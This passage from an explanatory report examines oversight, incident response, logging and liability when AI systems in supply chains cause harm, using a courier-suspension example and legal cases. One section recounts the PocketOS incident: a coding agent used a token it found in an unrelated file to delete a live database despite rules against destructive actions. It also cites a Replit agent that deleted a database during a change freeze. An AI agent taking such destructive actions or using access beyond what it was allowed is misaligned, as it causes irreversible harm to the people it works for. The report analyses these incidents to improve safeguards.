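Wrongful suspensions are a better reason to pay for review. With the invented figures used earlier, review cost the carrier more than it saved when 2% of suspensions were wrong, but it would pay for itself, even without fines, if more than about 3.6% were wrong. The true rate could be far higher. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared. These are self-reports, and people with a grievance may be more likely to answer, but a carrier that has never checked its own rate can't assume it is 2%.

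Uber's defence also weakens the argument about cost. The company called the fine disproportionate partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. At ten minutes each, one person could have reviewed them all in 21 hours. The argument is stronger for temporary suspensions over suspected fraud, which were probably more numerous and more urgent. But a firm can often limit the danger without locking the account. The carrier could require a customer's signature for each of the courier's parcels until a dispatcher is free to review the case, which would make theft harder and let the courier keep working.

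For job assignments, the objection is much stronger. The foundation WIE International argues in a collective claim, set out in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation also breach Article 22. If Dutch courts agreed and applied the same reasoning to couriers, hiring reviewers would not solve the carrier's problem, because it makes too many assignments for people to check. The carrier would have to either show that automation is necessary for its contracts and provide human intervention to couriers who ask for it, or change how much an assignment depends on a courier's personal record.

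## Stopping a faulty system and reconstructing the decision

Reviewing suspensions one at a time works when mistakes are rare. If an update causes many wrong decisions at once, the carrier has to stop the system, undo the damage and find the cause, and it needs the other firms' help for most of this.

### A faulty update, hour by hour

Suppose the model supplier moves its customers to a new version of the model at 1 a.m. on a Wednesday. The new version classifies the complaint "the parcel wasn't where I asked for it" as an accusation of theft. The carrier has the confirmation setting turned off, which the vendor's instructions allow in this case. From 6 a.m., the system suspends 15 couriers an hour, up from the usual five.

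By 8.00, 30 couriers have lost their accounts, about 20 of them because of the update. A dispatcher notices how many couriers are phoning, and the shift supervisor halts suspensions at 8.05. The last column is written as if the AI Act's postponed duties already applied.

| Time | Step | Who can do it | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | Notice the fault | Carrier, from the calls; vendor, from all its customers' figures | Both, through monitoring |
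| 8.05 | Halt suspensions | Carrier, if the product has a switch for it; vendor | Carrier, if it sees a risk to couriers' rights |
| 8.15 | Warn the retailer | Carrier | Nobody, unless the carrier has promised to |
| 8.30 | Warn other carriers | Vendor | Vendor |
| 9.30 | Restore the old model | Model supplier | Vendor |
| 10.00 | Reopen accounts and correct labels | Carrier for accounts, vendor for labels | Carrier, which answers to the couriers |
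| Next days | Find the cause | Carrier, vendor and model supplier, each with part of the evidence | Vendor, if the incident is serious |

The biggest mismatch is at 9.30, when the vendor has to correct the system but only rents the model. It can reinstall last week's version of its own software, but that won't help because the fault is in the model. If the supplier no longer offers the old version of the model, the vendor can at least stop counting theft labels towards the score.

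It is easy to forget to warn the retailer. The 20 wrongly suspended couriers had about 680 parcels in total. If the system cancels five of every 34, as it did on the Tuesday of the first suspension, 100 customers get no delivery and the retailer sees only "no courier available". The carrier can send the retailer a useful warning before anyone knows the cause. The carrier needs to list the affected orders, say what has stopped, and give a time for the next message.

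Three dispatchers can review the 30 cases in an hour and 40 minutes before reopening accounts. They can also reopen all the accounts at once and review the cases afterwards, which lets about ten suspected thieves work until their cases are reviewed. But unless the vendor also removes the theft labels from the couriers' records, their scores will stay below the threshold and the system will lock the same accounts again when the halt ends.

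Other couriers received their first undeserved label that morning and haven't noticed. They would be suspended if they received another next month, so the vendor has to rerun every complaint since one o'clock through the old model and check each label that changes.

### Why stopping can do harm too

Switching off only the faulty feature usually does the least damage, provided the vendor has built the system to allow it. Halting only courier suspensions lets a few dishonest couriers keep working. Halting the whole system also stops about 3,300 job assignments an hour that the fault doesn't affect, leaving customers without heaters or medicine. A supervisor who can only stop the whole system will understandably hesitate to do so.

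Rolling back to an earlier version restores the software but does not recover parcels or lost wages. The rollback time promised in a supply contract therefore covers only the software. The earlier version may also lack security fixes or be unable to read data that the newer one saved.

Wang and colleagues note that an AI agent restored to an earlier state can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Ordinary software avoids double payments by giving each request a key and refusing a second request with the same key. A restored agent writes the request anew, so the new key may not match the old one. If the vendor used an agent to refund the 100 customers and then rolled the agent back, some customers might get two refunds. To prevent this, the vendor can keep a list of completed actions outside the agent and check it before restarting the agent.

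### A fallback that people have practised

The remaining option is to make assignments by hand, which is necessary when the assignment software itself fails. At thirty seconds per assignment, the carrier would need 28 people to keep up, but it has three dispatchers, so it needs a simpler method than the software's.

If the system is stopped, dispatchers could give each courier the same streets as the day before. Every evening the system would export a list of couriers, phone numbers and areas to a file that can be opened when the system is off. At 34 parcels per route, 40,000 parcels require about 1,180 routes. If a tenth of the couriers are absent, three dispatchers can reassign their routes in about 80 minutes, at two minutes per route. Some parcels would be late, so urgent goods should go first.

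The carrier could test how well it copes without the system by running one depot by hand for a morning every three months and counting the late parcels. The first test might reveal that couriers can't scan a parcel without the app. The carrier also needs to test restarting the system, because the restarted system may send couriers to deliver parcels that customers already have.

Practising data restoration matters just as much. After a coding agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, its hosting company restored the data within 24 hours. The operator then added backups in more places, daily restoration tests, and protection against deletion, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. None of these measures changed the agent, which seems sensible because they also protect against a tired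 employee's mistakes.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's data

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. The founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system for testing changes.

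When its login details didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and sent a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

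Railway had a newer copy of the data. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company says it keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive connecting with Crane. By then, PocketOS had been in trouble for more than 30 hours. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from trying to reach someone who could arrange the repair.

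| Missing safeguard | What happened | Whose it was |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permission | A token made for managing web addresses could delete any volume in the account | Railway, which gave no clear warning; PocketOS, which left the token where the agent could read it |
| Approval | The command ran without anyone confirming it | Railway, whose interface for software didn't ask; Cursor, whose agent was only instructed not to |
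| Time to undo | Deletions on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but not those sent by software | Railway |
| Independent backup | The ordinary backups became unavailable along with the volume | Railway, for the design; PocketOS, for having no recent copy elsewhere |
| Emergency contact | Crane had no definite answer about recovery after 30 hours | Railway |

Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, a customer who wanted a token for changing web addresses could easily end up with one that could also delete its data.

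Railway's staff knew that software could delete data permanently. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, an employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made on the website.

Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can later write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to the action. The recorded command and token are much better evidence. The confession does confirm that the agent had rules against destructive actions, but they were only text in its instructions. The same weakness appeared in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, according to Fortune (2025).

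Of the missing safeguards, a window for undoing deletions was probably the most valuable, because it works even if the permission, the approval and the agent all fail. Railway added one within days, as announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). It still depends on a person, because a deleted volume stays frozen until an administrator uses a link that Railway sends by email, according to the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before many small companies have read their email.

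### The records behind one decision

PocketOS could identify the command that did the damage. A theft label is harder to explain because several steps at different firms produced it. The carrier and its suppliers need seven records to explain it.

| Record | In the courier's case | Who has it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The complaint, without the photograph | Vendor | What information was missing |
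| Model version | The version in use on Monday evening | Model supplier, and the vendor if it logs it | Whether an update changed the label |
| Instructions to the model | The vendor's text asking for a label | Vendor | Whether "unclear" was one of the options |
| Retrieved documents | Any delivery notes or address data the system looked up | Vendor or carrier | Whether one was out of date |
| Thresholds | Two labels, and the minimum score | Vendor | Why the label led to a suspension |
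| Later processing | The steps that turned the model's answer into a label and a score | Vendor | Whether the label really came from the model |
| Reviewer's action | Who reviewed the case, what they saw and why they agreed, or that the setting was off | Carrier | Whether a person made the decision |

Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong*, write that companies' connections to AI services often record inputs and outputs but omit the model version, instructions, retrieved documents, settings, thresholds and later processing. "Often" is a practitioners' judgment, not a measured rate. A carrier can check whether it has this problem by asking its vendor to reconstruct a suspension from three months ago.

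Without a version record, the firms may be unable to tell which configuration produced a disputed result. Retesting the system doesn't solve this, because the supplier may have replaced the model since. Jankov and Piernot point out that even the same model can behave differently depending on its inputs and the software around it.

The record of later processing is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by one type of agent system. In 26 of them, the model company's content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the work, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Because the sample included only failed runs, this figure isn't a general error rate. Something similar could happen to the courier if a customer's complaint contained swear words, the filter blocked it, and the vendor's software filled in "probable theft"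 as a default. An investigator whose log showed only the complaint and the label would blame the wrong firm.

The courier's suspension also depended on a label from the month before. So the firms have to keep each label's records for as long as the label counts towards the score, even if it has had no effect yet.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that firms can detect risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system works. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. The vendor of the courier system therefore has to work out which events are relevant. A log of times, labels and scores might satisfy an inspector without helping anyone explain a suspension.

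The vendor and the carrier must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The vendor usually can't see the model supplier's logs. Schnurr suggests that the supplier disclose whether such logs exist and share the relevant ones when the vendor suspects a risk or needs them for monitoring.

Under Article 72, the vendor must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. This monitoring could have exposed the Wednesday fault early, since a simultaneous rise in suspensions at several carriers suggests a common cause. As part of such monitoring, Schnurr wants suppliers to report newly discovered limitations and distribute fixes promptly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains this year's amendments, requires the European Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

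Under Article 73, the carrier must report a serious incident to the vendor immediately, and then to the authorities. The vendor must investigate and report to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises the qualifying harms, which include death, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. Twenty couriers each losing a morning might not qualify. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the new model flagged couriers with foreign names as suspicious more often.

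A quick repair can conflict with an investigation. The vendor must inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes. Before anyone restores the old model at 9.30, the vendor should save the settings, version numbers and logs, which takes minutes if somebody has prepared for it.

The vendor still depends on its Article 25 agreement with the model supplier for the supplier's help. The amendments add fines for breaching the duties attached to that agreement, which should strengthen vendors' bargaining position. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A batch of mistaken theft labels would hardly count as a serious incident.

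The amendments postponed the logging rules to December 2027 for listed uses, but did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from the legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert, treats both articles as having applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. The courier system's vendor could argue that the rule defining high-risk systems was also postponed, so its system does not yet count as high-risk. Makers of regulated products could argue the same, so the tracker's reading is also uncertain.

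The high-risk rules will also generally not apply to a system already on the market in December 2027 until its design changes significantly. Whether a new model version counts as a significant change will matter a great deal to vendors that rent their models.

Guidance on incident reports is also late. The Commission published a draft in September 2025, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

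Schnurr also suggests a shared industry database of incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity, so that firms can learn of faults beyond their own suppliers. Such a database needs corrections as well as reports. For example, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the backups as deleted and doesn't mention that Railway had restored the data, although it is dated the day after Crane announced the recovery.

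### Secrets and personal data in the records

A full record of the courier's case contains a customer's address, the courier's location and perhaps the neighbour's face. EU data protection law doesn't allow firms to keep such data longer than they need it. The vendor may also want to hide its instructions and thresholds from competitors, and from couriers who might learn how many thefts they could commit without being caught.

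The carrier can reduce the privacy problem by keeping full records only where they are likely to matter. Each year it makes about 22,000 suspensions and 14.6 million job assignments, and a short log is usually enough for the assignments. It can also blur faces, replace names with codes, and delete records on a fixed date unless someone has disputed the decision.

If the vendor keeps its instructions secret, it can give the carrier a digital fingerprint of them, a short code calculated from the text. Any edit to the text changes the code, so the carrier can later check that the text the vendor hands over is the text it used on the day. This fails if the vendor has deleted the original, so the contract has to require the vendor to keep it.

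Someone may still have to read the secret text to find the cause. Schnurr thinks firms can already arrange by contract for an independent examiner to read it. Sending the information to a regulator instead of the vendor is harder, because Article 25 frames the supplier's duty as owed to the vendor, and new guidance would have to settle when a report to the regulator is enough.

This year's amendments give the AI Office further powers over the systems it supervises, including many built by the same corporate group as the underlying model. The office can order a company to retain data, and can set terms of access to its case file to protect business secrets. These powers would normally not cover the courier system, because its vendor and model supplier are separate companies.

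An examiner might take weeks, which is acceptable for finding out why the update failed but too slow for a courier who wants to work that morning. The courier rarely needs the secret parts. The delivery photograph and the customer's instructions are enough to show that the first suspension was wrong, and the carrier can share both with the courier after blurring the neighbour's face.

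## Who pays and who is blamed after harm

The delivery photograph can clear the courier of theft, but the courier has still lost the day's earnings. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm in AI supply chains: recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. For the courier, reopening the account is recourse and deleting the theft label is repair. Reparation is harder to get because one of the four firms has to pay, and each can blame the others. The paper mentions earlier research on this "many hands" problem, in which people easily shift blame or lose track of it.

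If software injures someone, EU law largely spares the victim this argument. If it only costs someone money, the outcome depends mostly on contracts.

### Compensation for defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantially modified one can count as a new product.

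The directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Its preamble says that the developer of an AI system should count as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. A component can also be intangible, so in the courier example the vendor would be the system's manufacturer, and the model supplier would probably be a component manufacturer.

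Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it withholds relevant evidence that it has. This presumption does not apply to logs that the manufacturer never kept.

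Nobody was hurt in the courier's suspension, so showing what the directive covers requires a different example. Suppose the vendor's software also controls the motors of the carrier's electric cargo bikes. After an update, a motor surges at a crossing and the courier breaks an arm.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment for the broken arm | Yes | It results from a personal injury |
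| Six weeks of lost earnings | Yes | They result from the same injury |
| The courier's phone, also used privately | Yes | The directive excludes only property used exclusively for work |
| Family photographs stored on the phone | Yes | They are not professional data |
| The carrier's bike | No | The carrier is a company, and the bike is business property |
| The retailer's lost sales | No | The retailer is a company, and lost sales are not a listed type of damage |

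The retailer's claim fails on two grounds. Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, as the European Parliament's summary of the directive also states. Article 6 limits the damage covered to death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of non-professional data. Under the preamble, pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any such damage, does not trigger liability by itself.

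The second ground also rules out a claim by the suspended courier, who is a natural person but has lost only money. The courier could recover six weeks of lost earnings after a broken arm, but not after a false theft label. A courier who became clinically depressed after a wrongful suspension might have a claim, but would have to show that the software was unsafe and not merely unfair.

The directive removes an earlier €500 threshold and a ceiling on liability, according to the chart *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, so people who have a claim can seek small or large amounts.

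### When several firms caused the same injury

If the surge came from a faulty component, both its maker and the vendor are liable, and the courier can claim the full amount from either. The firm that pays can then try to recover a share from the other. The component's maker is not liable if the defect lies in the vendor's overall design or in instructions the vendor gave. So if the vendor used a sound model for an unsuitable purpose, only the vendor would be liable.

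The vendor also can't reduce what it owes the courier by showing that the carrier had neglected the brakes. It has to pay in full and pursue the carrier separately. None of the firms can use a contract to exclude this liability towards the injured person. The directive does let a manufacturer agree not to pursue a small company that supplied a software component, which may help start-ups sell to larger firms.

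A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software or an update under the manufacturer's control, so the manufacturer can't avoid liability by proving that an earlier version was safe.

### Caps, and who is left with the loss

The retailer's lost sales depend on its contracts, which usually contain a liability cap, the most that one firm will pay another however large the loss. Suppose a faulty update cancels orders throughout December, and the retailer loses €300,000. The carrier has capped its liability to the retailer at €200,000. The vendor has capped its own at a year's fees, €60,000, and the model supplier at the €5,000 it earned from the vendor. If every firm has broken its contract and pays up to its cap, the loss ends up like this:

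| Firm | Loses or pays | Recovers | Left with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retailer | €300,000 | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| Carrier | €200,000 | €60,000 | €140,000 |
| Vendor | €60,000 | €5,000 | €55,000 |
| Model supplier | €5,000 | €0 | €5,000 |

The carrier bears the most loss, even if the fault was in the model, because it promised the retailer much more than the vendor promised the carrier. The €140,000 it bears is slightly more than the cost of reviewing every suspension for a year. The actual result could be worse for the retailer and the carrier, because software contracts often exclude lost profits altogether.

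The model supplier can reasonably defend its low liability cap. It earned €5,000 and had no say in what the vendor did with the labels. If it faced unlimited claims, it would raise its price or refuse the business, and a firm can insure a known maximum more easily than an unknown one. But with its liability limited to €5,000, it has little financial reason to delay an update for another week of testing. The vendor could ask for a higher cap on one specific failure that the supplier can easily avoid, such as changing the model without notice.

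### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover another firm's losses, usually after an outsider makes a claim. If couriers sue the carrier because the vendor set a careless threshold, a vendor that had indemnified the carrier would pay its legal fees and any compensation.

The carrier has to check who indemnifies whom, because a vendor's standard terms may require the carrier to cover the vendor against every claim about a suspension. If a court then held the vendor answerable for its reliability score, as the EU's Court of Justice held SCHUFA answerable for its credit score, the carrier would pay for the vendor's mistake. The carrier also needs to know whether the liability cap applies to the indemnity, because a €1 million indemnity under a €60,000 cap is worth €60,000. Even an uncapped indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay, so the carrier may want proof of insurance.

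Payment terms can affect human oversight too. The vendor might agree to cover wrongful suspensions only if the confirmation setting was on. This gives the carrier a good reason to leave the setting on, but it also lets the vendor argue that the dispatcher who clicked "confirm" made the decision. The contract should therefore say that the vendor still pays if its screen left out information the dispatcher needed.

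### What JPMorgan said about its customers' agents

*Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade publication ActuIA, reports that JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear the losses it causes.

According to the Chinese news article *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限 戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (中财网, 2026), JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on the bank's earnings call that customers who authorise an outside agent to access their accounts must take responsibility for that decision. *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) covers the same call and quotes a bank spokesperson, but reports only that JPMorgan blocks outside agents that try to log in with customers' details. The first-hand basis for the claim therefore seems to be a spoken remark to investors, which is weaker than a contract term about losses.

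The bank publicly promises its customers more. Chase, its consumer business, says it reimburses unauthorised transactions if the customer reports them promptly. But a payment made by the customer's own AI agent may not count as unauthorised. Under the US rules on electronic transfers, a payment is generally authorised if the consumer gave the payer access to the account and hasn't told the bank to withdraw that access. The drafters had people in mind, and it is unsettled how the rules apply to software that misunderstands its instructions. Mike Lozanoff, who runs JPMorgan's services for merchants, told an interviewer that it isn't clear who must put things right when an agent buys something by mistake, according to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*.

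Some banks already have terms that go much further than Dimon's remark. Law Insider, a contract database, lists a clause from four banking agreements that covers services to which a customer gives login details. Under it, such a service "shall be your agent (not ours)", and the customer is responsible for all its transactions and must indemnify the bank. The clause appears to be written for services that collect account data, but its wording fits an AI agent just as well.

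Business customers have the least protection. Under Salem Five's *Digital Banking Terms and Conditions*, a consumer who fails to report a disclosed security code can lose no more than $50 if somebody uses it without permission, but a business is liable for all unauthorised use of its codes. If the retailer gave an agent its banking codes and the agent paid the carrier's invoice twice, the retailer would have to ask the carrier for the money back under terms like these.

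A bank can also limit what agents can do. The broker Charles Schwab plans a controlled connection that would let outside models read balances but not transfer money, 中财网 reports. The German bank Scalable Capital lets AI assistants place trades only after the user approves them, and doesn't let the assistants make payments, according to Hong. These limits seem better for both sides than an indemnity, because they prevent some of the losses that an indemnity would only shift from one side to the other.

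### When a company's software makes a promise

If no contract term settles the matter, a court has to decide who is responsible for the software's output. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. According to another page on the site, the airline did not accept requests after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

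In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one section of the site more than another.

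The ruling doesn't bind other courts. It rests on the airline's failure to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that if the law treats AI like a human agent or a machine, the user's responsibility depends on what was foreseeable and which precautions the user took.

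A carrier that blames its software in a dispute with a courier should still expect to lose. If its app showed a courier that an account would stay open until Friday and then locked it on Tuesday, the courier would have relied on the carrier's own app. Whether the vendor must reimburse the carrier is a separate question.

### When the vendor acts for its customer

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests whether the person harmed can sue the vendor directly instead of the customer that used its software. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. He says one rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

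Workday argued that it only sells software and that its customers do the hiring. In July 2024 the court let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' legal agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. According to the complaint, employers had delegated to Workday the task of rejecting some applicants and passing others on, which their own staff traditionally did. The court contrasted this with an employer sorting a spreadsheet by its own criteria, where the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. It dismissed a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

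In May 2025 the court let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. In July it extended the group to people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. This step was preliminary, and the court can reverse it once it has more evidence. The orders through July don't establish that the software discriminated against anyone.

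The reasoning resembles the EU court's in the SCHUFA case. A vendor's position depends on how much of the decision it takes over. The courier system's vendor, which scores couriers and locks their accounts, is closer to Workday than to the maker of a spreadsheet. But US employment discrimination laws usually don't protect self-employed couriers, and an unfair suspension isn't necessarily discriminatory.

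### When two companies' systems make a contract

Disputes between businesses are often about whether a deal that no person approved is binding. The UN's commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national laws. As Reed and colleagues summarise it, whoever uses an automated system is responsible for the transactions it makes, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way.

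If the retailer's software orders 120 heaters when it should have ordered 100, the manufacturer has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the retailer has to take them. If the software orders 10,000, and the retailer has never bought more than 200, the manufacturer ought to ask before it ships them. The rule gives a business partner a reason to check unusual orders, which can create an intervention point outside the company that made the error.

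The two firms will argue about what counts as "unusual". They can reduce these arguments by agreeing that any order above, say, €50,000 needs confirmation from a named buyer. The model law has no legal force until a country adopts it, and it doesn't cover compensation for couriers or other outsiders.

### The liability rules that Europe dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that could have helped both the suspended courier and the retailer. It would have covered fault-based claims by individuals and businesses for any damage that national law recognises. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, they could also have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the harmful output. The claimant would still have had to show that the company was at fault.

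The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about the withdrawal in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, parts of which do not yet apply.

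Neither argument quite fits the gap in the law. The new product liability rules already cover injuries caused by software, just as they cover injuries caused by a charger. They don't cover lost money or discrimination, and a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service. Van Sparrentak's proposed liability act would address that last gap by including development and testing. On the other side, the AI Act sets duties and fines but gives the courier no general right to compensation. A breach of the Act may help to prove fault under national law, but the withdrawn directive offered more than that.

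European politicians disagree about whether the law has gaps, though not strictly along party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, counts the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, maintains that the AI Act is sufficient for autonomous agents. The United States also has no federal law that comprehensively divides liability among developers, deployers and users, although 中财网 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI companies should not get immunity.

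### The person nearest the accident

The party that pays for harm is often not the one that is blamed. Employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work, so if a dispatcher confirms a wrongful suspension, the carrier will usually have to pay any compensation, though the dispatcher may still lose their job.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the risk that a human operator will be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused much more on the operators' errors than on how the automation had shaped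 them. In the many-hands problem, by contrast, nobody takes the blame. Both problems can occur in the same company if its managers each escape responsibility and leave one employee to carry it.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found faults in several places:

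- The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its mind about what she was. Its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.
- With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised an emergency and then held back from braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.
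- Vasquez had been looking at a phone for much of the journey. The board considered that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
- Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. It had video of its operators but rarely checked it.

The board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and lack of adequate measures against their growing complacency.

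Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. By then Uber had resumed tests in Pittsburgh with two people in each car. Arizona charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

The case fits Elish's idea only partly. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear duty to watch the road, so she had more control than the carrier's dispatcher has over a theft label. But people who watch a machine work well for hours tend to stop watching closely, and only Uber could add a second operator, check the videos or change the one-second delay. Uber's decisions on these matters contributed to the death, and no individual faced criminal charges for them.

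### Whether naming people in advance prevents scapegoating

One argument for naming accountable people in advance is that blame otherwise falls on whoever was closest to the harm. The investigation in Tempe began with the person in the car. If Uber had recorded which executive was accountable for reducing the crew, that person would have had to explain the decision too. Naming people also gives them a reason to object beforehand. A head of operations who knows they will be held accountable for wrongful suspensions is more likely to refuse a busy-season shortcut.

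The opposite argument is that people will use a list of names to assign blame, and the list may be most precise about those with the least power. A company can easily write that the dispatcher "confirms suspensions". It is harder to name one person responsible for a weak model, a poor screen and a target of 60 cases an hour, because several managers and two other firms contributed to them. Once the dispatcher's name is on the form, the managers can treat the matter as settled. Naming might also make dispatchers reject every doubtful case to protect themselves.

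Both effects are plausible, and there is little direct evidence on which is more common. The second seems likely when a company names only the last person to act before the harm. If the carrier also names who approved the threshold, who accepted the screen without the photograph and who set the dispatchers' workload, an investigator can examine several decisions rather than just one click.

The carrier can also record requests that managers turn down. If the head of operations asks for a second dispatcher in November and the director refuses, the entry should include the request, the refusal and the reason. If a batch of wrongful suspensions followed in December, the director would have to explain the refusal before anyone disciplined the dispatcher.

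## Whether human intervention makes partners trust each other

Companies also justify paying for named contacts and human reviewers by saying that business partners will trust each other more if they know a person can step in. Nobody seems to have tested this plausible claim directly, and whether it is true depends partly on what trust means.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect it to do something that matters to you, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The model is about one person trusting another, but researchers who study firms have borrowed from it. Assurance differs from trust because it rests on checks, such as an audit, a penalty or a right to have a decision reversed.

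An increase in business after a company adds human intervention is weak evidence of trust. Suppose the carrier gives the retailer a named contact who can reinstate a cancelled delivery within an hour, from Monday to Saturday, and the retailer responds by sending more parcels. If it holds back its Sunday parcels, when the contact is unavailable, it is relying on the contact. If it sends those too, it has probably begun to trust the carrier, unless no other carrier works on Sundays. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trust if they have no alternative, or if someone powerful would punish the other side for cheating.

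### The argument for a named contact

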